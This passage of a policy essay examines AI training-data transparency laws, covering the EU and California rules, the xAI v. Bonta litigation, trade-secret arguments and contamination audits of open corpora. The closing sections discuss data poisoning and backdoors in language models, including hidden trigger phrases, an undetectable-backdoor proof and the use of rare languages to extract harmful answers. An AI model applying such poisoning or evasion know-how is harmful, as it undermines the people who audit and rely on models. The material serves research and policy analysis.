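Shen and colleagues give a more general account of why transparency laws disappoint the people they are meant to help. They compared the aims of these laws with the disclosures each aim would require and identified three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law aims to do and what it makes developers publish. Protecting copyright requires membership queries, which ask whether a particular work was in the training data, but no current policy appears to require developers to answer them. Checking whether a developer has complied with licensing law instead requires knowing where the data came from and on what terms. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* needed both kinds of information.

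Part of this gap comes from lobbying. Shen and colleagues traced California's AB 2013 through the legislature, where opponents objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Amendments then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges instead of exact counts. The EU template changed in a similar way. The AI Office's January 2025 draft asked for the overall size of each type of data and a separate domain list for each type, but the final template kept neither requirement intact.

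The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with food labels, because campaigners often ask for "nutrition labels" for AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agency gave up random testing. AI training data is harder to check than food. An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot confirm most of what its developer discloses, and must take even the answer to a membership query on trust unless somebody can inspect the data.

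California has the weaker enforcement of the two jurisdictions. Shen and colleagues expect any action to come under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private claimant could not collect those penalties and would have to show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose rather than by the training.

A developer that discloses honestly gives potential claimants evidence. Shen and colleagues argue that a rational developer may prefer to break the transparency law rather than risk copyright or privacy claims. *Bartz* makes this plausible, since Anthropic paid more for each of 482,000 books than the maximum California penalty for one violation. The case also began with something Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily. The incentive to break the law is weaker in the EU, where fines are far larger, but a developer there can avoid a fine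 by filling in a template that does not require titles.

The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is accurate and complete. Few consumers will read it, and those who do may have no alternative if every model that writes well was trained on copyrighted text. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because it was safer to declare too much than too little. Google does something close to this in its California statement, which says that its datasets may include copyrighted material, used under licence or as the law permits. That would be true of almost any corpus.

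The evidence for the three gaps is uneven. Readers can check the reasoning that links aims to disclosures, but the predictions about developers' behaviour rest on incentives and on analogies with food and home loans. The impact gap also matters less for copyright than for consumer choice, because a rightsholder who learns that a developer used her book can act alone, without waiting for thousands of customers to change their habits.

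### Itemised lists and a presumption of use

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted for a report that calls for a European register of every copyrighted work used to train AI models, with a record of whether the artists had opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The report also calls for a rebuttable presumption of use. If a developer failed to meet its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had trained on the claimant's work until the developer proved otherwise. The vote has no legal force, and new EU legislation would need a proposal from the Commission.

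France has gone further. After talks between rightsholders and AI companies failed to produce an agreement, Senator Laure Darcos introduced a bill in December 2025 to create a legal presumption that AI developers have used protected works. As Darcos drafted it, the claimant must first produce some indication that makes the use plausible, such as a feature of the model's output. The burden of proof then passes to the developer. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), an analysis by an intellectual property firm, points out that the bill changes only the rules of evidence and gives rightsholders no new right over their works. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and a committee of the National Assembly approved its single article without changes by early June.

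At the committee stage, Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement n° AC9*, proposed exempting developers from the presumption if they met their transparency obligations under Article 53 of the AI Act, which include publishing a summary. The committee rejected the amendment. Had it passed, a developer could have escaped the presumption even if a novelist could not find her book in its summary.

The European Parliament's proposal would encourage disclosure, because a developer that disclosed enough would avoid the presumption. This would counteract the incentive to stay silent that Shen and colleagues describe. But "enough" has to mean a list of works. If filling in the present template were enough, every developer that did so would be safe, and the novelist would be no better off. The French bill could discourage disclosure, because it earns a developer no protection and may help a claimant. A pirate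 library on a domain list could be the indication that a claimant needs, so a developer worried about the presumption would have another reason to publish vague answers.

In either version, the party that holds the records has to search them. The novelist cannot search a corpus of several trillion words, but a developer that kept its data can check it for a distinctive passage from her novel. The presumption would also encourage good record-keeping, because a developer with poor records would struggle to rebut it. It could be unfair to a small firm that trained on someone else's dataset and never had the full records.

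Britain has debated the same question without settling it. In 2025, members of the House of Lords led by Beeban Kidron repeatedly voted to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used, and the House of Commons repeatedly removed the requirement from the bill. The resulting Act instead required the government to report on copyright and AI. That report, published in March 2026, found that the creative industries wanted more transparency but that people disagreed about what developers should disclose and how, and the government decided it needed to do more work.

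Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which passed 10,000 signatures in the summer, asked for a statutory duty to disclose training works in enough detail for creators to identify their own, negotiate licences and be paid. The government replied on 27 August 2026, accepting that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights" but not committing to a duty. It said any requirement would have to be useful in practice, workable and proportionate. Officials are looking at best practice as part of a wider review of how creators can control their work online.

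### The case against work-by-work disclosure

Developers have practical objections to an itemised list. Copyright applies as soon as somebody writes a text, without registration, so nearly every web page is copyrighted and a list of the works used would have to cover almost the whole corpus. At 80 characters per address, a list of the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix would take up about 250 gigabytes. A developer that kept its logs could store this cheaply, but an address does not identify who owns the text, and nobody could afford to trace the owners of billions of pages. A novelist looking for her work in the list would also not know which addresses carried it.

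Books are easier to list because they have titles and identifying numbers, and the *Bartz* settlement produced a usable list of 482,000 of them. A duty limited to books, films, recorded music and similar catalogued works would therefore cost much less than one covering the entire web. But it would leave out bloggers and most photographers, for whom a tool that searches the text of the corpus would be more useful than any list.

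Biga (2026) objects on economic grounds in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank. Meta Platforms, which develops its own AI models, funded the research. Biga counts a presumption of use and compulsory licensing among the major barriers that the EU's opt-out system spares developers. He argues that if every piece of content needed permission, so many owners would hold a veto that nobody could use the data effectively, and companies would move to countries with looser rules. He estimates that keeping the opt-out system, rather than requiring prior permission, would preserve €942 billion in additional EU output by 2035.

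That figure comes from a comparison with an opt-in regime, where developers need permission, and Biga assumes such a regime would slow AI development substantially. It therefore does not show what disclosing an itemised list would cost. A presumption of use falls between a disclosure rule and a permission rule. It does not require a licence, but it could make one the cheaper option for a developer that cannot prove what it left out.

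The meaning of "use" is also unclear. A work in a developer's pool may not reach its final mix, and a model could train on a work indirectly, through a review that quotes two pages of *The Ferry Clerk* or a synthetic summary written by another model. Shen and colleagues, who favour membership queries for copyright, concede that membership is "an inherently fuzzy concept". A search for matching strings misses paraphrases, so a developer could truthfully answer no even if its corpus contained a paraphrase of the whole book. A law could deal with much of this by specifying which stage of training and what length of match count as use, though any definition would exclude some uses that authors care about.

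Developers' most direct answer is that copyright holders may have nothing to enforce. Szpunar addressed the legality of training for completeness and concluded that the text and data mining exception permits it as a rule, although he called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues, 2026), which received funding from Google, also finds that the exception covers training where there is no valid opt-out. According to the think tank CEPA, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has also said that AI training benefits from the exception. If they are right, an author who never opted out has no claim over a lawfully accessed copy, so disclosing its use to her would not help her sue.

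The argument is weaker for an author who did opt out, or whose book the developer took from a pirate site. The exception applies only if the developer had lawful access and respected opt-outs, and an outsider cannot check either condition without knowing which copy the developer used and when. Developers' reliance on the exception is therefore a reason for some disclosure, at least to the rightsholder concerned.

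Disclosure to copyright holders need not be public. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on a Belgian law that lets press publishers negotiate payment from online services. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that a country may require the services to give publishers the information they need to work out the payment, provided that the information is limited to what is necessary and that publishers keep it confidential. The case concerns the online use of articles, not AI training, and the opinion does not bind the court. But in it, Szpunar treats giving information to rightsholders as separate from making it public.

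The last objection is that copyright can be enforced when a model produces text. Biga argues that authors keep their protection at that stage even under the most liberal rules on training, and that the training stage may not be the best place to defend them. Claimants can also collect evidence from the output themselves. GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, won a case against OpenAI in Munich in November 2025 over song lyrics that its models had memorised. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible, in certain circumstances, when the chatbot's answers reuse an article so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

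Control over outputs protects an author against copies and close substitutes. It does not help her refuse the use of her book for training or charge for that use, the two rights the opt-out is supposed to preserve. Claims over outputs are not easy to win either. The summary of Like Company's dolphin article probably does not infringe under Szpunar's test, because almost nothing in it came from the article.

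## Why developers say disclosure would let rivals copy their models

The records that would let a novelist trace her book through a corpus would also interest the developer's competitors. Developers gave this as a reason for secrecy before any law required disclosure, and they have often cited safety as well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covered the model's exam results at length but withheld how the dataset was built, along with the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

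Three years earlier, OpenAI had published a table for GPT-3 that listed five sources, with the number of tokens in each and its share of training. Filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60%. The company did not explain what was in two of the sources, Books1 and Books2. When GPT-4 came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety, but that safety would matter more as models became more capable.

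Developers have since given the two reasons both together and separately. In Brussels, they warned the AI Office about both trade secrets and security vulnerabilities. In California, xAI has relied on commercial harm, and its lawsuit is the first major test of whether an American state can require developers to describe their training data.

### The commercial argument

The fullest public version of this argument is in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in January. xAI argues that models differ largely because their developers have found different data. Many developers that want a model to be good at law will collect text from the websites of federal and state courts. Some will also think of Justia, a free legal database, or the Government Publishing Office, and one might assemble a private collection of briefs on common legal questions.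 If that developer had to name its sources, its rivals could collect the ones they lacked without having to search for them.

xAI makes similar claims about size and cleaning. Competitors that knew how much data it used could estimate what they were missing, and its cleaning methods would show them which data it believes improves a model most. It also argues that a combination of sources can be secret even if every source is public, and cites a California court that accepted this for other kinds of information. To keep its own data secret, the company has staff sign confidentiality terms, limits access by role and by time, and runs exercises that simulate a breach.

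Olmo 3's mix of training data sources supports part of this argument. Finding the mix took many training runs, but a rival could copy it at almost no cost, and trade secret law is meant to protect that kind of information.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI went further in its appeal, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. How much a partial list reveals depends on how its entries are chosen. Suppose a developer uses 100 sources and a rival already has 95 of them. If the developer names ten at random, the chance that the list includes at least one of the five missing sources is about 42%. The EU's domain list instead contains the sites that supplied the most content, which other developers' crawlers are likely to have found already. A list of the ten most unusual sources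 would be far more useful to a rival, but no law requires one.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day, PPC Land (2026) reports, it published a short disclosure that it described as revealing no trade secrets. The dispute is therefore about how much more California could demand. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win, among other things.

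The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the US Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. xAI argues that AB 2013 amounts to an outright seizure because a published secret is worthless. It argues alternatively that the law is a "regulatory taking", for which courts weigh the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested. xAI began developing models in early 2023, almost a year before the bill was introduced, and the law covers systems released as far back as 2022.

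Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won a takings claim over a trade secret. He suggests that California could present disclosure as a condition of selling in its market, although that reply is weak for models released before the law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that companies could claim a taking only for data they had submitted while a statute promised them confidentiality. xAI has no comparable promise and relies on general trade secret law. Its claim to have been surprised is also weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025, after the governor signed the bill.

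Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, and on takings he did not need to settle most of these questions. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But xAI had described the industry in general, not its own data. PPC Land notes that xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". The company did not allege that it had a unique dataset, one much larger or smaller than its competitors', or an unusual way of cleaning its data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

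American courts regularly accept confidential details under seal, so a developer could offer proof of a secret without making it public. xAI itself cites an order protecting OpenAI's training data in a copyright case as evidence that the information is valuable, and it could describe an unusual source to the judge under seal.

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being silenced and from being compelled to speak. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to most rules that dictate what a speaker must communicate. They are more lenient about commercial speech. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The looser *Zauderer* test covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

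xAI asked for strict scrutiny and argued that the law also discriminates between viewpoints, because it exempts systems for security, aviation and defence. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, finds that argument weak, since an exemption based on a system's purpose does not obviously favour an opinion. Judge Bernal ruled that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people choose between products, and he applied *Central Hudson*.

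This part of the case was closer. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the order. The judge wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, since someone might want to know, for instance, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he also thought further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that California demands more than it needs to. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which was not enough for an injunction.

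A law must give fair notice of what it requires, and xAI argued that AB 2013 is too vague to do so. The law does not define "dataset", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" should run to 100 words or 100 pages. Judge Bernal pointed out that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and that the statute's twelve topics make the requirement clearer. He left some questions for later, including whether the law covers data a developer considered during development but did not train on.

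The vagueness claim also makes the takings claim harder to prove. If xAI cannot tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard to show that the law requires it to reveal its secrets. Goodwin notes that xAI acknowledged in its complaint that the statute does not explain how detailed the summary must be. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general statements, and Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts these, xAI will have to explain why its own statement would do it more harm. California could remove much of the uncertainty by issuing guidance, but in court it declined to rule out enforcement against xAI, which is partly why the judge allowed the company to sue.

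### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in March. In its opening brief, it argued that the state's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", which Judge Bernal himself had said was generally insufficient. It accused him of speculating that California might find a better reason later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also argued that xAI had not identified one specific trade secret it would have to publish.

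Several outside groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting California, to offer the judges arguments or expertise. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to an ingredient label and want the judges to apply the looser *Zauderer* test. Their examples of interested readers include parents worried about chatbots trained on child abuse images, and companies that could face liability for the AI products they buy. Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that also argues for a relaxed standard, which is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech and is siding with a state that compels speech.

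The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, joined AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in urging a US appeals court to uphold California's AI transparency law. They argue that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also joined a brief supporting the state.

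xAI argues that the details in a training data summary are too technical for consumers and useful mainly to competitors, while California argues that they are useful to consumers and too general to reveal a secret. Both could be partly right, because some facts are much more useful to one audience than the other. Someone about to type in a medical problem would care a great deal that a model was trained on users' conversations, but a competitor would learn almost nothing from that. The number of tokens from a particular legal archive would matter to a competitor and to hardly anyone else. Hattingh adds that the date range of the data helps users judge when a model's answers may be out of date.

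According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing on 18 November 2026 where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the twelve topics are a minimum and the statute sets no upper limit. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection. Judge Bernal has paused his proceedings in the meantime, and the law remains in force.

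Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that broad reasoning by the appeals court could threaten AI disclosure requirements across the country, even if xAI loses. The Ninth Circuit recently took a narrower approach in another disclosure case. On 9 November, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The judges could split AB 2013 similarly, for instance by treating a yes-or-no answer about personal data differently from a description of how each dataset serves the model's purpose.

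### What a rival could learn

The courts have not had to decide how useful training data information is to a competitor, because xAI has not described its own data. Research on open models gives a better idea. Its usefulness depends on whether the rival learns the names of sources, their proportions, the filtering rules or the data itself.

| Information | What EU and California law require | What a rival would still need to do |
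|---|---|---|
| Source names | EU: large public datasets and the top domains. California: sources or owners | Collect or license the data, filter it and find a good mix |
| Proportions | EU: one size band per type of content. California: number of data points, in general ranges | Collect similar sources and train |
| Filtering rules | EU: handling of opt-outs and illegal content. California: whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Apply the rules to its own crawl and train |
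| The data itself | Nothing | Train |

Naming a common source helps rivals very little. Every developer knows about Common Crawl, so learning that OpenAI used it saves a competitor no work. Naming a rare source can help more, but if a developer has an exclusive licence for an archive, a rival that learns of it still can't use it. If the licence is not exclusive, or the archive is free, the name could save the rival a long search. xAI's argument is therefore strongest for sources that are obscure but available to rivals.

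Knowing a model's data sources and their proportions can be enough to rebuild its training corpus, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA models in 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) listed seven public sources with each one's share of training, and described how Meta processed them. Within two months, the company Together and its partners had followed this recipe to assemble RedPajama, a public copy of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Two researchers at Berkeley then trained OpenLLaMA on RedPajama and got results comparable to the original on most of the tasks they tested.

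This is the best evidence for the developers' position. But the imitators also had a full description of the model's design, and every source was public, so the evidence does not show that a rival could do the same from a public summary. The EU template does not require proportions or processing steps in that detail.

Meta's next paper, on Llama 2, described its corpus only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta may have had legal as well as competitive reasons for saying less. Eleven days before Llama 2's release, authors had sued the company, citing the Books3 entry in the earlier table. A developer that calls its sources a trade secret may also be protecting itself from copyright claims, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive matters more.

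The proportions in which a developer mixes its training data are valuable even apart from the data itself. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) kept a public corpus, the Pile, fixed and changed only how often a model trained on each part. It used a model with 280 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to choose the mix. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on that mix, then reached the same accuracy as one trained on the default mix, 2.6 times faster. A competitor that learned such a mix could skip the search. It would gain less if its own sources differed, since the best share for "web pages" depends on which pages they are and how the developer filtered them.

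AB 2013 could come closer than the EU template to revealing the proportions of data in a developer's training mix. If California interpreted AB 2013 as requiring a separate number of data points for each dataset, even rough ranges would show which sources a developer used most. xAI's objection to that reading is reasonable. OpenAI avoids the problem in its statement by giving a single figure for all its data.

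Filtering may matter more than either. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers standard training code and a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, so that they could compare ways of selecting data while keeping the rest fixed. The best method used a small classifier trained to recognise text resembling good answers to questions, and kept only the highest-scoring tenth of the documents. A model with 7 billion parameters trained mainly on the filtered data scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It beat the previous best model with open data by 6.6 percentage points and used 40% less computing power.

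A precise filter is therefore a plausible trade secret. Hattingh likewise distinguishes the rule from the fact that a company filters, since a company that had invented a new rule for selecting data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Neither law requires developers to disclose the rule itself. A published filter would also interest attackers who want their text to pass it. A secret filter loses value as researchers publish good ones, because the developer then has only its advantage over the public filters to protect.

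A competitor with a developer's training data could skip collecting, filtering and mixing it, as well as any labelling done by people. Some developers release their data voluntarily, and rivals can use it to build competitive small models. The *DataComp-LM* model, trained on a dataset that anyone can download, performed about as well on MMLU as Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, whose data Meta did not publish, and needed far less training.

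The largest Olmo 3 model, whose complete data and code have been available to rivals since 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Its developers compare it with other downloadable models of similar size, not with the leading commercial systems. The gap between Olmo 3 and those systems does not show how much secret data is worth, because the leading companies also spend far more on computing power and staff, and no experiment has separated these advantages. Measuring the value of the data would require training equally large models on a secret corpus and an open one. Only a company with a secret corpus could run that test, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

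### Copying without a data list

Competitors can also learn from a model directly through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This requires no information about the stronger model's training data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with answers and written reasoning from Google's Gemini. With a method that made it reason for longer, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

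Distillation can replace much of the expensive data from the later stages of training, but a rival still needs a broad corpus, or somebody else's open model, to start from. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the imitations to be about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual accuracy, coding and problem solving showed much less progress on tasks that were rare in the copied answers. The *s1* model started from a capable open model that was already pretrained.

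On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique, and American developers use it too. Elon Musk "seemingly" admitted that xAI had trained on OpenAI's models, according to the headline of a Wired story listed in AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 30, 2026* (2026).

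People who change jobs also take knowledge with them. An engineer who had worked on a corpus could know its proportions and filters, neither of which is in any public summary. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to hire its engineers and obtain its secrets through them. A federal judge dismissed the case in June because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

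A data list still has some value to rivals that have these other routes. A company that can't stop rivals from querying its model may still want to keep its sources secret, because a list of sources can complement what rivals learn from the queries. But a public summary adds little for a well-funded competitor that can already distil the model, hire people who built it and read detailed recipes for open models. A small developer with one unusual dataset has more to lose, because that dataset may be its only advantage.

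### Private loss and public harm

The think tank Open Future argues that trade secrecy cannot be a blanket excuse for withholding information about training data. The evidence on recipes supports this, since it shows that secrecy is much more valuable for some items than for others. A developer has a strong claim for its filters and proportions, a weaker one for the names of its sources, and almost none for whether it trained on personal data or copyrighted books, so it should have to make the claim separately for each item. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that xAI is claiming as proprietary a collection of personal, commercial and copyrighted material that it got from other people. xAI's answer, that a selection can be secret even if its parts are not, is legally sound, but it protects only the selection as a whole and does not justify refusing to tell an author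 whether their book was used.

AB 2013 has no trade secret exemption, so developers cannot claim trade secret protection for individual items under it. California's SB 53, a law on the risks of the most advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj describes this as a safety valve that reduces the risk of takings claims but may somewhat reduce transparency. The EU addressed the problem by leaving the most sensitive items out of its template.

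The loss of a trade secret falls on the developer. Its rivals may gain as much as it loses, and customers may get better or cheaper models, at least for a while. The public could still be worse off, because companies might spend less on finding good data if they cannot keep the benefit. Whether the developer deserves compensation is part of the takings claim. But if a disclosure helps someone poison a model or find illegal images, the harm falls on people who never owned the data, and paying the developer would not repair it.

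Most of the evidence in this debate concerns developers' own losses. The two sworn declarations xAI cites in its motion are about competitors and how the company guards its data. RedPajama and *DataComp-LM* show that a good recipe helps others build a similar model, but they don't directly show whether it helps them attack one. xAI also treats AB 2013's exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems as proof that California knows training data is valuable. But a legislature could exempt a military system because secrecy protects the people who rely on it, or because ordinary consumers don't use it, and neither reason implies that the data is commercially valuable.

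The two kinds of harm overlap when the competitor is a foreign power. If the US government considers it dangerous for Chinese developers to catch up, anything that helps them copy American models becomes a public concern, and recipe experiments become relevant to security. But the September advisory was about distillation, and a developer using this argument against a public summary would have to show that the summary gives such a rival something it can't already get from the model's outputs.

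CAIDP argues that safety is a reason to disclose. It contends that removing certain data from a corpus is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so unless it discloses something about its data. OpenAI did not explain in its 2023 report how a description of GPT-4's dataset would endanger anyone. To establish a poisoning risk from disclosure, for example, a developer would have to show that attackers could alter a source it named and did not already expect developers to collect it.

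## Whether open training data helps defenders or attackers

Some researchers want less disclosure because they fear poisoned data, but others think the same risk is a reason for developers to publish more. The second group borrows an argument from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The programmer Eric Raymond argued in the 1990s that if enough independent people review a program, somebody will easily spot each bug. If the same holds for a training corpus, outsiders will notice errors, planted text and leaked test questions that the developer missed.

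Outsiders can try this on a few models, including Olmo and Apertus, because their developers publish the data, code and weights. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the finished model.

### What outsiders have found

Developers measure models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for leaked questions. They found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results, word for word in one of the post-training datasets. The Olmo team had used a new method, described by Ettinger and colleagues, to keep test questions out of the second-stage data, but the puzzles were in a later dataset, which the team has since corrected.

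Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes. One model picked out training texts similar in meaning to the test questions, and another judged whether each pair posed the same problem. Every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one counterpart in the data, as did 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best of developers' usual methods for removing test questions caught only 6.5% of these counterparts.

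Rewritten copies of test questions in training data can inflate a model's scores. In one experiment, researchers rewrote half the questions of a reasoning test and mixed them into training data at roughly the rate at which such copies occur by accident, four in 10,000. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, although the models had not trained on those questions. Someone comparing two closed models cannot check whether their training data contains such copies.

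Outsiders have found planted text too. Some tools trap AI companies' crawlers in mazes of automatically generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) checked whether this nonsense reaches training data by searching part of FineWeb, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. It found one maze page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's language filter had accepted the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The researchers expected to find about one, because Common Crawl had captured 34 maze pages in the relevant crawl and a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3% of such pages.

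Reviewing a whole corpus has become easier. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a search index for complete training datasets, whereas a 2021 audit covered only 1% of Common Crawl's files because the researchers lacked the hardware. Sampling can be enough to detect widespread problems. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took small samples from 11 open Chinese corpora and found polluted text in many of them, though much more in some than in others.

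*OLMoTrace* starts from a model's answer and finds matching text in the training data. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so a computer can find a passage without reading everything. For one Olmo model, the index covered 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and tracing an answer took about 4.5 seconds on average. When the model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found web pages containing the same words, with addresses a reader could check. It also traced a line in a Tolkien-style story to hobbit fan fiction.

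A match proves that the words were in the corpus, but *OLMoTrace* warns that it does not prove the model got them from that document. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) also found that the OLMoTrace tool performed poorly on longer pieces of code after their variables were renamed.

These results support the many-reviewers argument when reviewers know what to look for. Spiesberger and colleagues had the test questions, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* used archived copies of the maze pages. Someone searching for a backdoor would usually know neither the phrase that triggers it nor what the model will then do.

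### Why a corpus is harder to review than a program

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that the comparison with software fails because reading a training corpus doesn't show how the model will behave. Programmers write code for other people to read, and a reviewer can usually work out from it what the program will do. The corpora of leading models are also too large to inspect in the necessary depth, even with automated tools.

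Poisoned data also need not resemble the behaviour it causes. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a model learned a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training data. The altered documents that taught it the sequence made up less than 0.005% of the corpus. The team developed the method to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained on their data, but a reviewer who searched only for the harmful text would miss a malicious version. Zingg and colleagues also cite a theoretical proof that an attacker could plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with full access to the model.

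Even if a reviewer finds a backdoor, developers cannot repair a model as reliably as they can patch software. A software patch usually changes a few lines and reaches users through an automatic update. Further tuning of a model sometimes only makes the behaviour harder to detect, and retraining from scratch is expensive. Correcting the data does not change existing models, including any that trained on the ZebraLogic puzzles before the Olmo dataset was repaired. The reviewer might also be unable to tell who was responsible, because the developer could have planted the text or unknowingly collected it from a website that somebody else had altered.

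Users of an open model must also trust its developer's claim that the published weights came from the published data. They cannot confirm this by retraining the model, which is expensive and never gives exactly the same weights, and cryptographic proofs of training are not yet practical for large models. Many open models are also trained on text generated by closed models, whose training data reviewers cannot inspect.

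Zingg and colleagues also argue that openness can help attackers. Models are more likely to comply with a harmful request in a language that was rare in their training data, so an attacker with the corpus could count the text in each language and pick a rare one. This is plausible, but the corpus would save the attacker little work. Anyone can discover the weakness by asking the same question in several languages, and one study the paper cites found it in GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI had kept secret.

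Much of Zingg and colleagues' case shows that open data protects users less than open code does, not that it makes them less safe. A backdoor in a closed model is just as hard to remove, and outsiders have even less chance of finding it. They conclude that open data and weights do "not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models", but accept that open data lets people check for leaked test questions. They also expect better tools for finding backdoors to make open data much more valuable. Expectations based on open-source software may have been too high from the start, since they cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

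### How little poison a model needs

A model can learn a backdoor if enough documents pair an unusual phrase with a certain behaviour. Ordinary tests will probably miss it, because nobody running them will type the phrase.

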